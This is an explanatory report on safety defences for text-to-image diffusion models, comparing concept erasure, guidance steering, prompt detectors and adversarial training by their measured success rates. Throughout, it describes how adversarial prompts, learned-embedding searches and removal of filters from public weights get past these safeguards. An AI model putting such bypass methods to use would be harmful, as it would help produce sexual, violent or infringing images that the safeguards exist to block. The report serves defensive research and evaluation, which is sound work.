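# Adversarial training and model-level moderation in text-to-image models: what they block and how well it has been measured

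## What are these defences, and where do they act?

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web. These include pornography, violence and the work of living artists, so the models can produce similar images. To prevent this, developers can screen the prompts and pictures that pass through a service, or they can alter the model itself. Altering the model is called model-level moderation. In adversarial training, which adds to model-level moderation, developers search for inputs that defeat the altered model and train it to resist them.

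### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the safety research concerns diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until an image remains. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran this process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on its pixels, which required far less computation. Stable Diffusion follows their design.

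An autoencoder compresses images into latents and turns latents back into images. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, written *c* below. Between them sits the denoiser, a U-Net in older models and a transformer in newer ones, which predicts noise. To train it, the developer takes a captioned image, compresses it to a latent *z*, and mixes in random noise ε, more of it the higher the step number *t*. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's vectors, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights θ to make the squared error small:

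$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Nothing in this objective separates permitted subjects from prohibited ones. The denoiser learns whatever lowers the error on the training images.

Generation reverses this process, starting with a randomly drawn latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that noise, then repeats both steps on the result. The early models considered by Rombach and colleagues did this 25 to 1,000 times. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the clean latent into an image in a single pass.

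The prompt influences the picture at each of these steps through cross-attention layers. In these layers, each region of the unfinished picture produces a query, and each vector of the prompt produces a key and a value. The region then receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. Many safeguards edit only these layers.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the usual means of strengthening the prompt's pull. During training they blank out the caption at random for some share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one (∅). During generation the program computes both predictions at each step and extrapolates:

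$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction. A guidance scale α of 1 gives the plain prediction with the prompt, and in practice α is larger. If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, α = 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, well beyond either. Higher values produce pictures that are more typical of the prompt and less varied. Ideally, adding this term moves the latent towards regions where a classifier would assign a higher probability that the picture fits the prompt, though Ho and Salimans warn that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any such classifier.

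If a prohibited concept replaces the prompt and the bracketed difference is subtracted instead of added, generation moves away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early safeguard, does this during generation. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used the same subtraction as a training target, which changes the denoiser's own weights. Their method is called ESD.

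### One request, from prompt to picture

A hosted service usually filters both the user's prompt and the generated image. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues, describes such a system as a prompt checker, a diffusion model and an image checker in series.

A prompt checker, which may be anything from a list of forbidden words to a large language model, first accepts or refuses the prompt. If it refuses, the generator never runs. An accepted prompt goes to the text encoder, and any safeguard that acts from there until the decoder finishes is model-level moderation. The developer may have changed the text encoder's weights so that words for a prohibited concept produce the vectors of something harmless, or changed the denoiser's weights, either throughout or only in its cross-attention layers. Alternatively, the developer may have left all the weights unchanged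 and added code that adjusts the prompt's vectors or the guidance formula during generation. Finally, an image checker releases or withholds the finished picture. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) describes the checker bundled with the first Stable Diffusion, which withheld any picture whose embedding was too close to one of 17 preset concepts.

Defences inside the generator either change its weights or steer generation without changing them. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses this division, sorting existing safeguards into "training-based" and "training-free" methods. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the weight-changing methods further. Some fine-tune the model, correcting its weights in many small steps. Others solve one least-squares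 problem and write the solution directly into the cross-attention matrices, which is much faster.

Filters remain the more common choice in deployed services, according to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *AEIOU* that most companies prefer to detect and refuse unsafe content because changing the model may spoil harmless images. An image checker can examine the actual image, but only after the service has used the compute to generate it. A prompt checker needs little compute, but a general-purpose text classifier may be a poor match for how a particular generator processes prompts, so prompts written for that generator can get past it.

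### Why public weights change the question

Users of a hosted service have no access to its filters, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them decides which code to run around the model. Gandikota and colleagues started from this problem in Stable Diffusion, whose image checker was a separate piece of public code that users could disable. The checker left the generator itself unchanged, and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) still gives this limitation of filtering as a main reason for editing the model.

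Steering largely shares this weakness. It is implemented in the code that runs the model, not in the weights, so a developer with an open model can easily remove it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out. Of all these defences, only a change to the weights is part of the model file itself.

Developers can also keep unwanted material out of the training data. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tried this with version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Gandikota and colleagues then tested the result on I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 prompts for inappropriate pictures that was released with Safe Latent Diffusion. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filtering the data roughly halved the count, and any further correction this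 way would have required another full training run. Editing a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, and Gandikota and colleagues' own method took 1,000 update steps.

In 2023 they also believed that nobody could circumvent such an edit, even with access to the weights. But by 2025 Kim and Qi could list a family of attacks that bring erased concepts back, some of them without any access to the denoiser. Adversarial training is supposed to make erasure withstand these attacks.

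### Two terms in loose use

In this report, model-level moderation means any safeguard that acts inside the generator, either by steering generation or by changing the model's weights. It does not include screening the prompt or the finished image. Its largest branch is concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept.

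Surveys classify these defences differently. Zhang and colleagues divide them into internal and external safeguards. They class Latent Guard (2024) as external because it leaves the text encoder frozen, adds a small layer on top and refuses prompts that fall too close to a prohibited concept. Kim and Qi class the same method as concept erasure by fine-tuning the text encoder. They also count as erasure a language model that detects and rejects prompts before generation starts. Success rates for "concept erasure" in one survey and "internal safeguards" in the other therefore cover different sets of methods.

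Adversarial training has a more exact origin, in work on image classifiers. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restates the standard objective, which goes back to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \eta} \ell\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and ℓ its error. The inner part searches for the disturbance δ, no larger than η, that most increases the current classifier's error. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that worst case. After the adjustment the old disturbance may no longer work, so the search starts again. This repeated search distinguishes the method from adding a batch of difficult examples to the training data once.

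*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this scheme to concept erasure in a method called AdvUnlearn. The inner search looks for a prompt that makes the edited model draw the erased concept again. The outer step edits the text encoder so that the prompt fails, and uses a retain set of harmless prompts to preserve the model's other abilities. Such methods were rare at first. Only three of the 17 model-editing methods that Zhang and colleagues compared in 2024 took adversarial prompts into account.

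"Adversarial training" also has meanings unrelated to blocking prohibited images. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026), it means training the generator against a second network, a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. This method aims to make images look better and doesn't involve searching for prompts or blocking concepts.

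### AEIOU, a detector under the wrong heading

The label "adversarial training" can be misleading even within safety research. In their introduction, Jin and colleagues name three defence strategies and cite an example of each. Their example of model-level moderation, Safe Latent Diffusion, fits because it steers generation, but AEIOU does not fit as an example of adversarial training.

AEIOU is a prompt detector. Wang and colleagues noticed that a text encoder's final output mixes everything in a prompt together, so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap there, while some of the encoder's attention heads (the parallel units inside each layer) keep them well apart. They run a collection of harmless and unsafe prompts through the encoder and record each head's output at the last position, where in CLIP, the encoder of the early Stable Diffusion models, the whole prompt's meaning collects.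 For each head they then compute the direction *u* that best separates the two groups, by a standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis:

$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_m - \mu_b)$$

The two μ are the average outputs for unsafe and for harmless prompts, and *S* measures the spread within the groups. Each head scores a new prompt by how far the head's output extends along *u*. If the average score over all heads is above a threshold near zero, the system refuses the prompt before image generation starts. The generator's weights don't change, and neither does the generation process for prompts that pass. In the scheme above, this is a prompt checker that uses the generator's text encoder.

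Jin and colleagues themselves, one page after the introduction, list the same paper among external prompt and image checkers.

When AEIOU's developers tested it as a detector with CLIP, it caught 98.3% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85% of harmless ones, taking 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. GuardT2I, a recent rival, caught 71% and wrongly flagged 7.8%. These results probably overstate AEIOU's accuracy. The harmless prompts were all photo captions, with any that contained a sensitive word removed, while the unsafe prompts came from other collections with a different style. The training sample also came from the same pool as the test. AEIOU flagged more than 96% of the I2P prompts as well, but when Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, 36% of it turned out to be safe or irrelevant. A detector that flags nearly all of I2P is either flagging many harmless prompts or partly recognising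 where a prompt came from.

AEIOU does not use adversarial training in the strict sense. Its ordinary training data include adversarial prompts, but these came from existing attacks and made little difference: a variant trained without them still caught 98.3%. A later step comes closer. Wang and colleagues attacked their own detector on 100 target prompts, assuming an attacker who has a copy of the text encoder and knows how AEIOU works, and succeeded on 31% of them. They then added 25 of the prompts that had got through to the training data, at fifty times the normal weight, and recomputed the directions. When they attacked again, the success rate fell to 7%. This is a useful gain from very little data, but one round of search followed by one refit is data augmentation, and it strengthens a filter rather than the image model.

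In the same experiment, the ESD edit alone held this attack to 13%, and ESD combined with the AEIOU detector held it to zero, so the filter and the edit evidently missed different prompts. The attack works on the text encoder and takes no account of the edited denoiser, so the 13% is weak evidence of how well ESD would resist an attack aimed at the edit.

From here on, adversarial training means training the generator, or a part of it, by searching for inputs that defeat its current version and making each update against those inputs.

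### What the tests measure

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs that yield a prohibited picture, so a lower ASR means a better defence. Kim and Qi use an "erasure success rate" that, despite its name, counts pictures in which the erased concept still appears, so a low number also means the defence worked.

A classifier, a vision-language model or a person may judge which pictures count, and the choice of judge affects the result. In the AEIOU experiment, the 31% came from a classifier, while a majority vote of three human raters gave 28% for the same attack.

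Two further numbers track the damage to everything else. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated pictures and those of real ones, and lower means closer to real. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. Researchers usually compute both on everyday captions. (Wang and colleagues also use a CLIP score to compare two prompts with each other, which is a different quantity.)

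Inputs to these models can be ordinary or adversarial. Ordinary prompts are written without trying to get round a safeguard. Some ask openly for prohibited content, while others merely tend to produce it, as many in I2P do. An adversarial prompt is built to make a safeguarded model produce what its developers meant it not to, and it may look like nonsense or like an innocent request. The search for one can be white-box, with access to the model's weights, or black-box, with access only to its outputs. These terms are also used inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call their stronger attack white-box, although the attacker has only the text encoder and must query the rest.

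A learned-embedding attack searches directly over the vectors that the text encoder would normally pass to the denoiser, including vectors that no typed prompt could produce. The attacker needs access to the model's internals, so a high success rate on this test means little for a hosted service that accepts only text. It matters more for a model whose weights are public, because anyone with the skill can download the model and run the attack.

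## How does model-level moderation work, and what does it block?

Most model-level moderation uses what the model already knows about a prohibited concept to suppress that concept. The developer supplies a name or short description, and the model's response to it determines which way to steer image generation or which weights to change. This keeps costs down because nobody has to collect prohibited pictures, but it also makes each method depend on the words the developer chose.

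### Steering during generation

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) extended the guidance formula that diffusion models already use. To the predictions with and without the prompt, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third, for a text *s* that describes what the picture should not contain. By default *s* is a list of 20 words and phrases, from "hate" to "cruelty", inspired by the content policies of services such as OpenAI's DALL-E. The program then subtracts a safety term γ inside the guidance bracket:

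$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \gamma\right]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,s) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the prohibited text would pull the picture. The factor μ sets how strongly to push back, separately for each number in the latent. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the prohibited text's prediction by a threshold λ or more. Everywhere else it equals the size of the gap between the two predictions, multiplied by a large constant *k* and capped at 1. (The published formula has a maximum in place of this cap, but the accompanying explanation describes a cap.)

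In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with one, and ordinary guidance with α = 5 gave 0.7. If the prediction with the prohibited text is 0.32, the prompt's prediction is below it, so the correction applies. With *k* = 1,000, the factor reaches its cap of 1, so γ is 0.32 − 0.2 = 0.12. The result is 0.2 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.12) = 0.1, which moves the picture slightly away from the concept instead of strongly towards it. If the prediction with the prohibited text were 0.1, the correction would not apply and the result would still be 0.7.

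Two further parameters limit the changes to the picture. A warm-up period leaves the first steps uncorrected so that the general composition can form, and a momentum term strengthens the correction where it stays in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues combined these into four settings and tested each on I2P with Stable Diffusion v1.4, generating ten pictures per prompt. They also measured FID on everyday captions.

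| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale *k* | Threshold λ | Inappropriate pictures on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood but may leave nudity in images styled as oil paintings. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings tend to use something closer to a dress.

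The evaluation used two classifiers, NudeNet for exposed body parts and Q16 for a wide range of inappropriate content, and counted a picture as inappropriate if either flagged it. Q16 also flags some unobjectionable pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that these false alarms alone roughly match the 9% at the maximum setting, so the true rate there may be close to zero.

How much SLD harms image quality is less certain. FID rose with every setting, yet in about 63% of ratings, users judged the SLD image at least as good as the undefended one. When Gandikota and colleagues reran the FID test to evaluate their own method, ESD, they got worse values for SLD, 18.71 at the medium setting and 25.29 at the maximum.

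SLD also reduces prohibited content that the prompt didn't ask for. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts consisting only of a country's name and the word "body", for 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. They traced this bias to the web images in the training data. With SLD at the strong setting, the average fell to about 9% and Japan's to 12%. A blocklist would have caught none of these prompts, and it would do little better on I2P, where an automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

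SLD works only if the model has learned what it should avoid, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data. The third prediction also increases the denoiser's work by 50% at every step.

### Fine-tuning away from a concept

ESD puts a similar subtraction into the weights, so that generation afterwards needs no extra code. The developer makes two copies of the denoiser. One, with weights θ\*, stays frozen. The other, with weights θ, learns to give the following prediction whenever it receives the erased concept *c*:

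$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the original model's prediction with no prompt. The bracket is how much adding the concept's name changes that prediction, and η sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. If the original model predicts 0.2 without the concept and 0.3 with it, the target is 0.1 for η = 1 and −0.1 for η = 3. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which still uses ESD as a baseline, writes the training loss as the squared distance between the equation's two sides.

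This target follows from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted each picture *x* to become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of the logarithm of such a probability. Rewriting P(*c* | *x*) with Bayes' rule and taking that gradient turns the fraction into the subtraction above.

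In each training step, the program uses the trainable copy to generate a partly denoised picture of the concept. It runs the frozen copy on that picture twice, once with the concept's name and once without, and combines the two predictions into a target. Then it adjusts θ to bring the trainable copy's prediction closer to that target. The only outside input is the concept's name.

The scope of the erasure depends on which layers are changed. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits erasing a particular artist's style. ESD-u changes all the other layers and weakens the concept whatever the prompt says. This suits nudity, which many prompts produce without mentioning it. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed features of that style from pictures in other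 artists' styles.

On the I2P prompts, ESD-u with η = 1 reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. It also reduced a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 7%. Raising η strengthened the erasure but lowered this accuracy further. The two reductions were 88% and 14% at η = 3, and 92% and 34% at η = 10.

Whole classes of objects were harder to remove cleanly. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes, one at a time. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the edit sometimes removed the crosses but left the building. Erasing a class also reduced recognition of the other nine, from 78.2% to 63.2%. *CRCE* (2025) attributes such problems to the training target, which includes only the named concept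 and no information about related or unrelated ones.

Results were better for artists' styles. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works scored 3.85, the unedited model's imitations 3.21, SLD's imitations 2.00 and ESD-x's 1.12.

Other fine-tuning methods train the model to replace the erased concept with a chosen substitute, such as "artist" for "Van Gogh". In Kim and Qi's general formula, the edited model's prediction for the erased concept has to match the original model's prediction for the substitute. ESD, by contrast, only trains the model to move away from the erased concept.

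### Calculating the new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a single calculation. Their method, UCE, changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values. Let *W*₀ be one of these matrices. The developer lists concepts to edit, *E*, and concepts to preserve, *P*, and chooses a new output *v*\* for each edited concept. UCE then finds the matrix *W* that minimises

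$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum moves the edited concepts to their new outputs, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. To erase an artist, the developer sets *v*\* to the original output for a neutral word such as "art". To moderate nudity, *v*\* is the output for an empty prompt. Because the expression is quadratic in *W*, setting its derivative to zero gives the exact answer:

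$$W = \left(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_0 c_j c_j^T\right)\left(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\right)^{-1}$$

The whole edit takes less than a minute. One matrix can nearly meet every constraint on a short list, but as the list grows the constraints conflict, and the solution spreads the error across them. Gandikota and colleagues measured this with 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. With 100 erased, FID on everyday captions was 15.09, against 14.49 for the original model, and the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 erased, the next number they tested, FID was 72.40 and the CLIP score 21.06, so the model had become much worse at generating images of any kind.

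UCE was more precise than ESD on objects. Recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6%, while recognition of the other classes was unharmed at 79.8%. UCE was weaker on nudity, where it cut the number of flagged I2P pictures by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u. An edit to the cross-attention layers can only change how the model processes particular words, and many I2P prompts contain none of the obvious words to edit. The 64% is 19 points below the 83% reported for the same method in the original ESD paper, although the two papers share a first author and both tests used the same 4,703 prompts and the same nudity detector.

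In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed a weakness in edits of this kind. A text encoder mixes information between words, so the vectors for the rest of a prompt retain traces of the target phrase. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the prompt's end marker, the model still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore begins with the words around the target concept in a prompt. It solves a least-squares problem much like UCE's, so that those words produce the keys and values they would produce if the prompt named something generic instead. For "airplane", the generic replacement might be "sky".

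Next, MACE deals with the phrase itself. The original model generates eight pictures for each concept, and a segmentation program marks where the object appears. MACE then trains a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, to reduce the attention from those regions to the phrase. This training concentrates on the later denoising steps because a portrait could still become anyone in the early steps, so a change there that targets one man named Paul would affect every other Paul. Finally, MACE merges the adapters into one set of weights with another least-squares solution, because averaging them makes them interfere with each other.

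Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way and reported better results than earlier methods on objects, celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles. MACE requires a separate training run for each concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) excluded it from its comparison partly for that reason, and partly because MACE depends on denoising steps and so doesn't apply to autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece. UCE can be applied to any model with the same kind of cross-attention matrices.

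### Policies instead of concepts

All of these methods either permit or prohibit a concept everywhere. However, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed 153 problematic prompts alongside the rules of large social media platforms in *Moderator*, and found that the rules depend on place, audience and context. For instance, Facebook permits some nudity in pictures about breastfeeding, health or protest.

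The Moderator system lets an administrator write a policy that describes the content to moderate as a combination of object, action and style. The policy also gives a reason and a method, which can be to remove the content, replace it or cover it with a mosaic. One policy in the paper removes pictures of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's, on the grounds of likeness infringement and fraud, but allows other pictures of him.

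To enforce a policy, Moderator first has the original model generate about 120 pictures of the prohibited content. It then fine-tunes a copy on these pictures, which makes the copy better at producing them. The difference between the copy's weights and the original weights θ is called a task vector, τ. Adding τ to a model strengthens the ability, so Moderator subtracts it. For a combination of *A* (Tom Hanks) and *B* (advertising McDonald's), subtracting τ_AB alone would also damage the model's ability to draw each of them separately. Moderator therefore adds back a task vector for each:

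$$\theta_{new} = \theta + m\left(\tau_A + \tau_B - \tau_{AB}\right)$$

The strength is set by *m*, which ranges from 0 to 1. For a replacement policy, the system subtracts the task vector for the prohibited content and adds one that links the same prompts to pictures of the substitute. A language model expands each policy beforehand with synonyms, narrower terms and plain descriptions, so that the edit covers more than the administrator's exact words. The process takes about 16 minutes for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 30 minutes for the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

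Fourteen people acting as administrators needed an average of 2.29 attempts to write a policy that passed a set of 20 test prompts. Passing did not guarantee a good edit. One participant wrote a policy that replaced Einstein with a bear and later found that the model sometimes drew other people as bears. Policies also interfere with each other. As Wang and colleagues increased the number of policies from 6 to 20, the model still suppressed the prohibited content, but its pictures of unrelated subjects got worse.

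The researchers then tested how well Moderator resists people trying to generate prohibited pictures. They recruited 32 participants from their own institutions, with an average age of 21.8, and assigned each of them two target pictures. For each target, participants had 15 attempts with the original SDXL and 15 with a moderated version. They didn't know the policies, and were paid one dollar, plus another for getting past the moderation. All participants soon succeeded with the original model. With the moderated one, 65% failed within 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times more attempts on average.

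This evidence is unusually direct, since most studies use fixed lists of prompts rather than human opponents. But the study was small and offered small rewards, and the 35% who succeeded did so by rewording prompts by hand. Wang and colleagues used harmless stand-ins, such as a cat in place of a snake and sweat in place of blood, to avoid exposing participants to harmful material. The model may hold more, or more varied, knowledge of the real targets, so the rate for those could differ. It is also unclear whether the 65% refers to people or tasks, because the text gives it as a share of participants while the accompanying chart counts tasks. Moderator was designed for a service or a parental control in which users can only send prompts, and Wang and colleagues left automated searches with access to the weights out of scope.

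### A comparison on ordinary prompts

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own tests, but the tests differed. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on the same model (Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 2022) with the same I2P prompts and the same judge. They were evaluating their own method, SafePatch, which performed best.

SafePatch freezes the original denoiser and adds a second network, a trainable copy of the denoiser's first half. At each step, this network adds a correction to the denoiser's prediction. To train it, Meng and colleagues collected unsafe prompts and had a language model change only the offending phrases. Stable Diffusion then generated pictures from the cleaned prompts, and automatic checks and human reviewers discarded poor matches. The added network learns the correction needed to produce the safe picture from the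 unsafe prompt. It also trains on ordinary captioned photographs, where it should leave the denoiser's prediction unchanged.

Meng and colleagues call SafePatch "external" because it does not change the base model's weights. This report treats it as model-level moderation because it acts on every denoising step. Like SLD, it offers little protection once the weights are public.

The comparison also included SafeGen, a 2024 method that fine-tunes the model and is meant to stop it from generating sexually explicit pictures, and the image checker that came with Stable Diffusion. The table gives the share of pictures that the judge flagged as unsafe.

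| I2P category | No defence | Built-in filter | ESD | SLD | SafeGen | SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 18% | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 26% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 27% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 19% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
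| Overall | 27% | 21% | 20% | 12% | 11% | 7% |

The overall figures combine categories with very different results. The built-in filter removed about two thirds of the sexual pictures but almost none of those showing illegal activity. ESD cut sexual pictures by more than half and violent ones by less than a fifth. This would be expected if the edit had erased only nudity, its usual target, but Meng and colleagues don't state which concept they erased. SLD's default text lists violence, theft, drug use and much else, and its reductions were similarly broad. Retraining on filtered data did little outside the sexual category, leaving Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an overall score of 24%.

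The ranking changes when only nudity is counted. Meng and colleagues tested this separately, using the country prompts and 200 sexually explicit prompts. SafePatch removed 94% of the nudity, ESD and SafeGen each removed 93%, and SLD removed only 49%. A developer concerned mainly with nudity would therefore choose ESD over SLD, although SLD looks much better in the I2P totals.

SafeGen was built to block sexual content, but it also cut violent pictures from 32% to 13%, which is harder to explain. Part of this drop may come from general damage to the pictures, since SafeGen's FID on everyday captions (lower is better) was 29.96, against 25.22 for the undefended model. ESD scored 24.58 and SafePatch 24.90, both slightly better than no defence. SLD ranged from 26.68 at its weak setting to 36.46 at its maximum. The paper does not give the setting behind SLD's 12% on I2P, so readers cannot tell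 how much image quality was lost to reach that figure.

The absolute percentages should also be treated with caution. The judge was again Q16 combined with NudeNet, and Q16's false alarms matter most when the rates are low. In another test by Meng and colleagues, this judge flagged 9% of SafePatch's pictures, but they checked the pictures by hand and found none that were unsafe. The gap between SafePatch's 7% and SafeGen's 11% could therefore partly reflect the judge's errors. The undefended model's 27% is also far below the 39% Schramowski and colleagues measured with the same model, prompts and pair of classifiers. The larger differences within the table, such as ESD's 26% against SLD's 14% on violence, are more reliable than the individual percentages.

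Meng and colleagues also trained versions of SafePatch for two other models. On I2P, the share of unsafe images fell from 14.82% to 1.54% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 12.35% to 0.82% with SDXL. Elsewhere, the paper reports a starting share of 24% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, not 14.82%, so the two tests must have differed in some way that it doesn't explain.

The early weight edits have performed worse in newer comparisons. In tests for *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which proposes a competing method, UCE reduced explicit content only slightly, and the model edited with ESD produced more unsafe images than the unmodified model.

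### The same defences against adversarial prompts

Meng and colleagues also tested prompts from two published attacks, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell, assuming an attacker who can send prompts to the service but cannot access the model's weights. The I2P totals are repeated here for comparison.

| Defence | I2P | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell, violence | Ring-A-Bell, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 55% | 96% | 81% |
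| SLD | 12% | 3% | 70% | 82% |
| ESD | 20% | 36% | 86% | 21% |
| SafeGen | 11% | 57% | 91% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 7% | 9% | 24% | 6% |

Some of the increase occurs because the attack prompts are more likely than I2P to produce unsafe pictures even without a defence, so the fairer comparison is with the first row. SafeGen more than halved the unsafe share on I2P but did not reduce it on SneakyPrompt. SLD nearly eliminated unsafe pictures on SneakyPrompt but had no effect on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. ESD cut the rate on those nudity prompts by about three quarters but barely reduced violence. A low rate on ordinary prompts did not predict how well a defence worked against either attack.

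SafePatch had the lowest rates on both sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, though its rate on the violence set was still 24%. Only SLD did better on SneakyPrompt. The paper does not state whether the attacks searched for new prompts against each defence. If they reused prompts found on other models, an attacker who targeted SafePatch directly might succeed more often.

None of these methods searched for such prompts when selecting what to erase. ESD trains on the concept's name, UCE edits a list of words, and even Moderator's expanded policies cover only the phrasings that a language model generated, so an attacker can look for inputs they miss. According to Kim and Qi, researchers responded by adding adversarial training to concept erasure, as in AdvUnlearn. *VisualErase* (2026) also says the robust methods were developed because erased models were vulnerable to alternative prompts.

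## How does adversarial training strengthen concept erasure?

ESD trains a denoiser to steer away from a concept when the prompt names it. Attackers then look for other inputs that still produce the concept. In adversarial training, the developer runs that search first, while editing the model, and erases the concept for each input found. The technique comes from image classification, where researchers have measured its benefits and drawbacks for years.

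### Adversarial training in image classifiers

A classifier that labels photographs correctly can fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers to withstand such changes, using the min-max objective given earlier. The cheapest way to search for a damaging disturbance takes a single step:

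$$x_{adv} = x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error. A single-step attack shifts every pixel in that direction by the full permitted amount, η. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the image back within the permitted distance of the original whenever a step exceeds it.

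Neither search is certain to find the worst disturbance. To see how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures. The runs ended at many different disturbances, but nearly all raised the error by about the same amount. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that a classifier trained against PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their classifiers were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

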